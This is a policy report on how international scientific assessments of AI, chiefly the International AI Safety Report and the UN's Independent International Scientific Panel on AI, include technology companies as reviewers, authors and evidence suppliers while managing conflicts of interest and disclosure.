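# Including industry in international scientific assessments of AI without letting it shape findings

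## What a scientific assessment is and how companies can influence one

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which a group of experts tells governments what researchers know about a question and how sure they are of it. The best-known series is by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was created in 1988. Other bodies assess the ozone layer, biodiversity, the causes of cancer and, since 2025, chemicals and waste. Several assessments of AI have been set up in a short time, including the International AI Safety Report, which the British government launched in 2023 with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union, and the work of a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025.

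All of these bodies have to decide what to do about industry. The companies that make a product often know more about it than anyone else, but they also stand to gain or lose from an assessment's conclusions. Experts who keep companies at a distance may miss important evidence, while bringing them in may leave governments with conclusions that favor the companies, or that other people suspect of favoring them. AI is a hard case because a handful of firms build the most capable systems and hold much of the evidence about them.

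### How an assessment differs from research, regulation and lobbying

People use the word "assessment" loosely. Kowarsch (2014), in *What are scientific assessments?*, gives it three features: experts produce public knowledge that bears on policy, synthesise the existing literature and state their confidence in each finding, and take account of rival viewpoints, including disputes about values. This definition does not automatically exclude a scientist with an unpopular view, even one who works for a company. The largest assessments usually have more than 100 authors and take four to seven years, while the new AI panels aim to report annually.

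An assessment mostly reviews existing research. The intergovernmental biodiversity platform, IPBES, tells its authors to do no new primary research, though they may re-analyse existing data and models. Any gaps and biases in the literature can carry over into the assessment, so a company can influence it by shaping the underlying studies years earlier, without contacting its authors.

A scientific assessment is also separate from regulation. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this separation to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. The committee estimates exposures and risks but leaves safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues argue that the split protects the scientists' credibility. The findings can still harm industry, because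 regulators act on them.

Assessment authors have to report the evidence on each side, whereas lobbyists start from a conclusion and look for support. Assessment authors also must not recommend a policy, a rule that most assessment bodies express as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

### The roles a company can hold

IPBES divides its process into four stages: governments and others request an assessment and set its scope, experts evaluate the evidence, governments approve the result, and people use it. A company or its staff can take part at any stage, in one of six roles.

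- An author drafts the text. Authors choose which studies to cite and how much weight to give them, and they write the sentences that everyone later quotes. They usually have less say over the questions, because the scope comes first.
- A reviewer comments on a draft while the authors decide what to change. Reviewers can point to missing evidence and press for softer or stronger wording. A company with a large staff can also send a great many comments, which take time to answer.
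- An adviser counsels the authors or organisers, sometimes before any writing starts. That makes it a good position from which to affect the questions.
- An observer may attend meetings but not write, vote or decide. Observers have little formal influence, but they learn early where the experts are heading and can prepare a response.
- A supplier of evidence hands over data, test results or studies, and so affects what the experts can read and when they can read it.
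- A funder pays for the assessment or, more commonly, for the research beneath it. Funding affects which questions anyone studies in the first place.

A rule that covers only authors does not cover the last two roles, which may matter most for technology companies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how the supplier's role has worked in social media research. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no independent way to check what they had received. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every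 experimental design, and the independent rapporteur described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

Funding can influence an assessment just as subtly. When scientists in a field use different methods, a company can fund those whose methods already tend to give results it likes, without interfering in their work or asking anyone to change a result. Those scientists then publish more, advance in their careers and become editors and reviewers. Presumably, they also become the people whom organisers invite to work on an assessment.

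### Why AI assessments need companies

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) lists information that is mostly held by companies: results of tests on their models, figures on how people use them, and observed impacts. Incident records belong on the same list, since the developer is often the first to see that something has gone wrong. The early work on the International AI Safety Report relied only on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary data. Peer-reviewed journals are too slow to fill this gap because AI systems change within months.

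Companies build nearly all notable AI models but publish a much smaller share of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), and universities alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, and for six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022. An assessment that uses only the open literature will therefore rely mostly on academics, many of whom study the leading systems from outside the companies that build them.

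Expertise is harder to count. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. In 2024, more than one paper in three had at least one author with a company affiliation. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found acknowledged company funding in about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, which they treat as a lower bound. Neither figure is evidence that organisers would struggle to find qualified people without company ties. Those who also have first-hand knowledge of the newest models are presumably much scarcer.

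Outside testers can partly substitute for company insiders, but they too depend on the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few developers, who set the terms of access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish.

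Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* that needing a company's data does not mean needing its staff on the panel. Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries that would receive confidential data, check or aggregate it, and pass on what they may share. Velasco and colleagues think AI panels will have to bring in private-sector expertise somehow, but concede that earlier panels never fully addressed the conflicts this creates.

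### Conflicts of interest, strong opinions and fraud

A conflict of interest is a current interest, usually financial or professional, that could impair a person's objectivity or would appear to a reasonable observer to do so. An engineer who holds shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest when writing about the safety of that developer's models. The term describes the engineer's position, not their conduct. As Bosten and Kleinberg also note, a person can have a conflict and never act on it.

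A strong opinion is different from a financial interest, though a professor who has argued for years that advanced AI threatens humanity, or that such fears are nonsense, may be as hard to persuade as a shareholder. Excluding everyone with firm views would exclude much of the field, but organisers can instead appoint people who disagree with one another. This works less well for financial interests, because employees of five competing AI companies may disagree about a great deal and still all prefer that governments leave the industry alone.

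Most of the influence that worries critics of industry does not involve fraud, which means fabricating or falsifying evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from statistics. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (p below 0.1) when they measured benefits to users' well-being. The election study applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but counted the effect as not significant because the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076. The effect would have been significant under the threshold used for well-being. Each choice is defensible on its own, so neither would break a rule against misconduct.

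The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal. Disclosure is a written statement of jobs, shareholdings, funding and other relevant ties, and recusal excludes a contributor from part of the work. Disclosure works only if people report their ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. It found that 49% of the articles had ties recent enough to require disclosure, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. About a third of the papers with academic editors were handled by an editor with ties of the same kind, and none of those ties were disclosed in print.

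According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI policy article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta.

Some of this is probably confusion more than concealment. Journals differ on how far back a tie counts (three years at *Nature*, five at *Science*), and many researchers don't seem to think of a past grant or collaboration as an interest. An assessment body that asks only about current interests will miss past ties that count at either journal.

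### Does funding change conclusions?

The best measurement comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review pooled the comparisons into risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the rate of an outcome among industry-sponsored studies divided by the rate among the others, so a value of 1 means no difference.

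| Outcome | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The first row means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for that row as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Most AI assessments are about harm, but the estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

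The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard quality checks cannot explain. Sponsored studies could also have better results because companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, and a pooled ratio cannot fully separate this effect from bias. But this does not explain why the written conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, as the last row of the table shows.

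Newer data point the same way. *JAMA Network Open*-style comparisons of funding within industry-backed research are rarer, but 

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 prominent trials with industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI. Bosten and Kleinberg think AI resembles medicine because researchers in both fields need expensive resources and companies in both profit from academic findings. AI also has weaker safeguards. Medicine has registries where researchers record trials in advance, so that others can notice when a trial goes unpublished. Journals that publish technology research do not typically require registration. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main association for computational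 linguistics did not require authors at its conferences to disclose conflicts of interest.

However, medical trials are easier to compare in this way, because most declare their funding and many share a design. AI studies vary far more. It is also less clear which results would favour the company. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI developer might welcome a finding that its model is safe, or a finding that it is alarmingly capable, if the second impresses investors. The counts of company ties in AI research measure affiliation, funding and citations, but not whether those ties changed the findings.

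The closest evidence from the technology sector concerns which topics get studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles with industry ties were over-represented in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics. This is consistent with the worry that company money shifts research attention from products to users, though the researchers say they cannot prove it.

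Cochrane's reviewers compared single studies, whereas an assessment has many authors and several rounds of review, which ought to dilute any one person's bias. This would do less about studies that a company never published, or about a slant across the literature as a whole. Reviews of many studies can be biased too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence that systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. It seems reasonable to expect some effect in the same direction for AI, though not necessarily of the size found in medicine.

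### Four questions for any assessment

Assessment bodies differ so much in size, subject and legal form that their rulebooks are hard to compare directly. They can instead be compared using four questions about the points where a company could have influence.

- Who writes? This covers whether company employees can be authors, who selects them, and whether they serve in a personal capacity, meaning as individual experts who take no instructions from an employer or government.
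- Whose evidence counts? Some bodies accept only published work. Others take unpublished company data, and then it matters who can check it.
- Who controls the final words? It may be the authors or a chair. It may also be governments, through line-by-line approval, in which they must agree on every sentence of a summary before publication.
- What do contributors disclose? The answer includes who sees the statements, whether anyone verifies them, and whether a declared conflict ever leads to recusal.

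## The International AI Safety Report: companies as reviewers

The International AI Safety Report keeps the big AI developers off its writing team but asks them to comment on a draft. The writers are free to ignore these comments. Companies can also influence the report through the evidence they publish, which makes up a good deal of what the writers cite.

The report originated at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, names the IPCC as the report's inspiration. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition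 in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Mila announced in July 2026.

### How a draft moves through review

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, describe their process in the opening pages. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then puts together a consolidated draft, which goes to the following readers:

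- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations
- 24 senior advisers, mostly well-known academics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- representatives of companies and civil society organisations

The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate".

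Companies therefore arrive late. By the time they see the consolidated draft, the writers have settled the questions and chosen most of the studies.

The report's scope narrowed between editions, which some companies may have welcomed. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, whereas the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a foreword, Bengio gives two sensible reasons for the change. He says that uncertainty about these risks is high, which makes careful analysis especially useful, and that a narrower report overlaps less with the UN panel's work. He also mentions "extensive consultation" on the change but doesn't name the people consulted. Several AI companies were defending copyright lawsuits at the time. Nothing suggests that any company asked for the change, but readers have no way to check.

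### The Chair's final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures that uses the project's original name, sets out the rules for the first edition. The Chair takes advice from the panel but makes the final decisions on the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, down to the wording. Governments do not approve the text line by line.

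The panel meets at least twice for each report. The Chair and the secretariat, which handles administration, try to bring panel members to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

The procedures give nobody else the right to a dissenting footnote, and they do not mention companies. The report therefore doesn't show when a company argued with the writers, whether the company won or lost. The rule was presumably meant to reassure governments, and it would be odd to give OpenAI a dissenting footnote in a document that assesses OpenAI's products. Still, recorded dissent is one of the few ways an outsider could learn what a reviewer wanted.

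Bengio and colleagues (2026) put this slightly differently, writing that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership. A disclaimer leaves ultimate responsibility with the Chair. The two statements are compatible if the Chair rarely overrules the writers, but neither covers what happens when he does.

This arrangement protects the report from companies quite well, because no company can block a finding or delay publication until it gets the wording it wants. But the protection depends heavily on who the Chair is. The procedures contain no test for conflicts of interest, no rule on recusal and no ban on company employees as writers. A Chair close to a developer could appoint its staff as writers and give its comments special weight without violating the procedures.

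In practice Bengio has not done so. The writers of the 2026 edition come mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none is listed as employed by a frontier AI developer. Governments, however, choose the members of the advisory panel, and one of those credited in 2026 is Hiroaki Kitano, a longtime Sony executive. Sony does not compete with OpenAI or Google on the largest models, but it develops AI, so companies are less strictly separated from the rest of the process than the list of reviewers implies.

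It is also unclear which rules governed the second edition. The 2024 procedures applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the organisers were supposed to review and update them before publishing another report. By October 2025, the UK government had logged one update to the page containing the procedures, a new list of panel members in July 2025.

### Who the reviewers were

The 2026 edition lists eighteen organisations as industry reviewers: Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Qhala.

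The company reviewers include five developers of large general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), a consultancy (Deloitte) and two small African technology firms (Digital Umuganda and Qhala). Each gets the same mention in the acknowledgements, although a frontier developer presumably has far more staff who can spend a week on a draft of more than 200 pages. The acknowledgements name the companies but not the people who read the draft, so a comment from Microsoft might have come from a security researcher or from its government affairs office.

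No Chinese developer is on the list, even though the International AI Safety Report cites technical reports by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent. Elon Musk's xAI is missing too. These companies may have turned down an invitation or never received one. Their absence matters most for the chapter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta and Hugging Face, which have a stake in such models, had a chance to comment on that chapter, but the Chinese companies that release many of the best ones were not among the reviewers.

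Thirty organisations are listed as civil society reviewers of the draft. One is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which fits badly on a list with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The label doesn't change NASSCOM's powers, since these reviewers can only comment, but anyone who uses the labels to count industry reviewers will miss it. Five others on the list (the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI) employ members of the writing team, so their reviews were not entirely external.

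The report also lists about 70 "informal reviewers" by name, without their employers. At least three of them held posts at AI companies: Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind, James Manyika at Google and Kush Varshney at IBM. Google DeepMind and IBM were also formal reviewers, so Google and IBM each had more than one way to reach the writers. Among the other informal reviewers, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger used to work at OpenAI, and Helen Toner sat on its board. Past ties don't necessarily make a reviewer friendly to a company. Toner, for example, was one of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

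### What readers can find out about contributors

Under the 2024 principles, reports should be transparent about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The 2026 edition is much more transparent about sources than about interests. It marks industry sources with an asterisk and publishes its definition of an industry source. It gives most named writers and advisers one line each, with an affiliation, and contains no individual declarations of interest.

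A listed affiliation is a poor substitute for a declaration of interests, because it does not cover shares, consulting fees or research grants and usually leaves out earlier jobs. The report lists Girish Sastry, a member of the writing group who previously worked at OpenAI, as "Independent". It lists two of its senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Ya-Qin Zhang, only with their universities. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

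A close reading of the reference list reveals some ties to industry. David Duvenaud, listed in the writing group as a University of Toronto academic, co-wrote two cited papers that carry the asterisk for industry, both by teams made up largely of Anthropic researchers. Bengio co-wrote another paper with an asterisk, on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. None of this is improper. People who know the field could probably have listed most of these ties from memory, but the report is for government officials, most of whom could not.

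The report also doesn't include the review comments or the replies to them, both of which the IPCC publishes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, for example, Meta asked for a softer passage on open-weight models or OpenAI sent a correction that made the text more accurate. Corrections may well be more common than requests to soften the text. A company that mostly sent corrections would lose little if its comments were published, and the Chair could point to them if anyone suspected otherwise.

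### Company evidence in the chapter on cyberattacks

For evidence from inside companies, the writers rely on what the companies choose to publish. The 2024 principles allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast.

The 2026 edition's section on cyberattacks is a good example of this, because developers can watch attackers use their products and almost nobody else can. The section cites 92 sources. AI developers published 19 of them: seven from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, four from Google, three from Microsoft and one from Amazon. Four more are papers written mainly by developers' staff, bringing the total to 23, or a quarter. Another nine come from other companies, mostly security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell protection against the attacks they describe.

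The developers' share, a quarter, matters more than its size may suggest because their publications are concentrated on what attackers do in the real world and how companies respond. Academics and public bodies supply more of the evidence on what AI systems can do in tests. The table gives some examples.

| Finding | Evidence cited | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to states use AI in cyber operations | Two OpenAI reports, one from Google, one from Anthropic | Credited to AI developers |
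| AI carried out 80–90% of the work in one intrusion | One Anthropic report | Credited to "one AI developer" |
| Experimental malware asks an AI service for new code while it runs | One Google report | Credited to "security researchers" |
| An AI system came in the top 3% in one hacking contest and solved nothing in a harder one | One Anthropic post | Stated as fact, developer unnamed |
| Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a critical flaw in a database engine | A Google post and an entry in the US government's vulnerability database | Stated as fact, Google named |
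| AI systems can probe laboratory networks for weaknesses by themselves | Two papers, neither mainly by company staff | Credited to researchers |

The International AI Safety Report qualifies this evidence in ways that a company wanting to exaggerate the danger would not. It says that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely show whether AI caused a trend, since attacks might also have risen for other reasons. In a table of threats, it says that AI is very likely to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to data theft seems limited. It also says that tests can overstate or understate what a model could do in practice.

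The International AI Safety Report does not discuss the developers' own interests in its text, and leaves readers to infer them from an asterisk. Anthropic decides which intrusions to investigate, which ones to announce and how to measure the share of the work that its model did. Such an announcement shows that the company is vigilant and that its product is powerful. It may also embarrass the company, which is a reason to believe it.

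The intrusion in the second row also shows how a qualification can be lost. The report attributes the 80–90% figure to "one AI developer" in the body text, but the key findings box at the top includes, without attribution, the claim that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous capabilities, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. When the edition came out, Bengio cited the same case in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) as an example of how efforts to reduce the risks were lagging behind. The claim may be correct, but one company's account of events on its own servers had become a headline finding of an international assessment, and that company was also one of the reviewers.

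Company evidence can also make AI look less dangerous. In the section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues write that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The source is a post by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, about what the company saw on its platforms during the 2024 elections. The text mentions neither Meta nor the elections, and applies the figure to social media in general. This seems to be a clearer problem than the Anthropic example, because the finding is reassuring, suits the company that produced it, and is worded more broadly than the evidence supports.

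### Where the asterisk falls short

The asterisk marks any source that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half of its authors at such a company. It appears beside the reference number in the text and in the list at the back, so readers can see it without turning to the list. Few assessments do anything similar, and it took the writers very little work.

The asterisk doesn't distinguish a developer describing its own model from a security firm describing somebody else's, although their interests differ. The report's writers also seem to have applied it unevenly. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, Google's on chain-of-thought prompting, and Google DeepMind's on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold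 also lack one. All of these came out in journals or conference proceedings, whereas preprints by the same companies generally do have the asterisk. The writers may have treated peer review as enough, or a software tool may have missed the affiliations.

The chapter on cyberattacks cites none of those papers, so its count doesn't change. But across the whole report, more of the evidence probably comes from industry than the asterisks indicate.

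Leaving company sources out would be worse. The writers would lose most of what is known about criminals' use of commercial AI models and would have to wait for academic studies. Anthropic published its account of the intrusion in November 2025, less than three months before the second edition came out, and few journals could have reviewed a paper in that time. A better remedy is to look for a second source, as the writers did for Google's Big Sleep agent, and to say in the text when there isn't one. Many claims about misuse won't have a second source until somebody outside the company can inspect its records.

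### Disputes over tone and independence

Bengio has warned for years that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and he directs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. Other leading researchers think such fears are misplaced. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed them as nonsense. A reader who agrees with LeCun has some reason to worry about a process in which Bengio picks the writers and makes the final decision on every sentence.

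The procedures partly answer this by requiring a range of views and a fair account of disagreements. The choice of people is a better answer. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. The writing group also includes Rishi Bommasani, who was lead author on the policy article that omitted some of its authors' company affiliations, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper that pointed this out. Such a group would be unlikely to endorse a manifesto, although its members cannot formally overrule the Chair.

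Bengio also tries to keep his roles as Chair and researcher separate. The report makes no policy recommendations, and he was speaking as a researcher when he told Transformer that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement. In the same interview he said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". That is milder than a recommendation, but officials may not always notice which role he is speaking in.

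The United States did not back the second edition. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version, for reasons it has not explained. The countries named on the 2026 advisory panel include China but not the United States. American companies stayed on as reviewers after their government left, with no US government nominee on the panel to contradict or support them.

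Critics could also question the role of the UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat. The secretariat of the 2026 edition had nine people from the institute and five from Mila. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on who should write. The institute also needs developers' cooperation to test frontier models before release, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no sign that this affected the report, and the Chair's authority over the text limits how much it could. Publishing the comments would help address this concern too.

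### Changes since the first edition

The main change in procedure is the addition of "Key Updates", shorter reports on particular developments published between the annual editions. The organisers introduced them in October 2025 and said in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire) that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios of how AI might develop.

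Publishing updates more often, such as every few months, probably makes the writers more dependent on companies. The first evidence on a new model is usually the developer's own account. Independent studies follow months later, so frequent updates will include fewer of them.

The host has stayed the same. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition from Montreal on 3 February. Bengio still chaired it, and the British government still held the copyright. Neither he nor the government appears to have announced a new host, a third edition or revised procedures by early December 2026.

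## The UN scientific panel on AI: company employees as members

The United Nations lets people who work for AI companies help write its assessment of AI. Six of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hold company posts, three of them at frontier AI developers. All 40 serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but the UN does not appear to have published the disclosures. By contrast, the big developers only comment on a draft of the International AI Safety Report.

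### Two designs that kept companies further away

Researchers outside the UN had proposed other arrangements. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do everything people wanted from an AI assessment. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and can soften its conclusions.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would publish one on the benefits and risks of AI in general every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent academics would write the other, on the risks of the most advanced systems, at least once a year. A different organization, such as the OECD or the International Science Council, would host it.

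Company data mattered mostly for the annual report. Pouget and colleagues thought that technically strong academics, free of government control, could build relationships with companies and judge whether their data were good enough to use. They advised against a purely scientist-led process inside the UN because they feared it would dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement. But if there could be only one process, they thought a UN-led scientific report was probably the most viable.

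Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to fit everyone into one structure. Their paper, which came out of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2025, responded to an early draft of the UN resolution. Companies would have had a place in it, but not at the centre:

- An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. It would be closed to anyone whom a government or a private company currently employs, and to anyone who earns significant sums from either as a consultant. Former employees could serve.
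- An industry advisory council, with members from large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft. It could add footnotes to the annual report if its members agreed unanimously. Civil society would get a council with the same right.
- Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts would prepare more detailed reports. Each could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society.

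Morse and colleagues argued that people in industry know more than anyone else about what AI systems can do, and would share more of it if the committee met them regularly. The council's right to object in footnotes is the cleverest part of the design. Developers that release their models openly and those that don't would rarely agree on the wording of a footnote, so the council would probably add one only when a finding bothered the whole industry. Readers would then see the objection and could discount it. In the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, companies object during the review process, where readers can't see it.

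Governments would have had much more power than companies under this plan. A council of 40 states would have approved the annual report and could have rewritten any sentence by a two-thirds majority. A company could presumably have asked a friendly government to propose an amendment.

### What governments agreed

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, according to its *FAQ*, and may add shorter "thematic briefs". It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its 40 members, no more than two of any nationality, elect their own co-chairs.

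The resolution created neither a council of states nor an industry council, and governments do not approve the text. This is close to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. There are now two reports, as they wanted, but scientists lead both, and Bengio has a leading role in each.

Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest. The FAQ gives no test for when a disclosed interest is serious enough to disqualify someone, and it does not mention recusal.

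In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke attributes the gap to the negotiations. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He recalls wide agreement that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, but disagreement about the role of governments. Developing countries wanted some say over the panel's administration and more say over who sat on it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the negotiators adopted a vague resolution and left the rules of procedure undefined.

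At the IPCC and IPBES, member states set the working rules, including those on conflicts of interest. On the UN panel, Oweke writes, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs draw them up. They are therefore writing rules that will bind themselves and their colleagues. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting, in March 2026, that they would establish their own working methods within a few months (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In the same speech, he described the panel's independence as "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards" (Guterres, 2026, *AI panel races against time*). At that point the safeguards seem to have been the duty to disclose and the general rules for UN experts.

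### How the UN chose the members

The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. The published criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions, sexes and levels of development, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments.

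None of these criteria concerned ties to companies. The UN lists the private sector among the backgrounds it sought to represent, so it included company employees deliberately. It probably had enough other candidates, with about 65 applicants for every place, so the better argument for choosing company employees is that they know things about AI development that academics don't.

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats objected to the panel's existence, calling it an "overreach" of the UN's mandate, but Digital Watch reports no complaint from them about its membership.

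Ukraine supported the panel but complained of a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The only Russian on the panel is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Russian state controls Sberbank, which also develops AI models, so government and company interests are hard to separate in his case.

### Members with company ties

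The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a short biography of each member. Six biographies include a current post at an established technology company or at Sberbank.

| Member | Nationality | Company post | Other posts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | None |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | None current |
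| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta | Programme chair of an AI conference |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce | Professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank | Chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Professor at a physics institute |

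Other members have founded companies or run small ones. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, though both now work mainly in research. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, co-founded Rappler, a news company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and has run a research laboratory in Zhejiang since 2023.

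Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company, presumably the first four in the table. He doubts that the panel can protect itself from the industry's influence while they are members, and mentions accusations that some of these firms suppressed unfavourable research by their staff.

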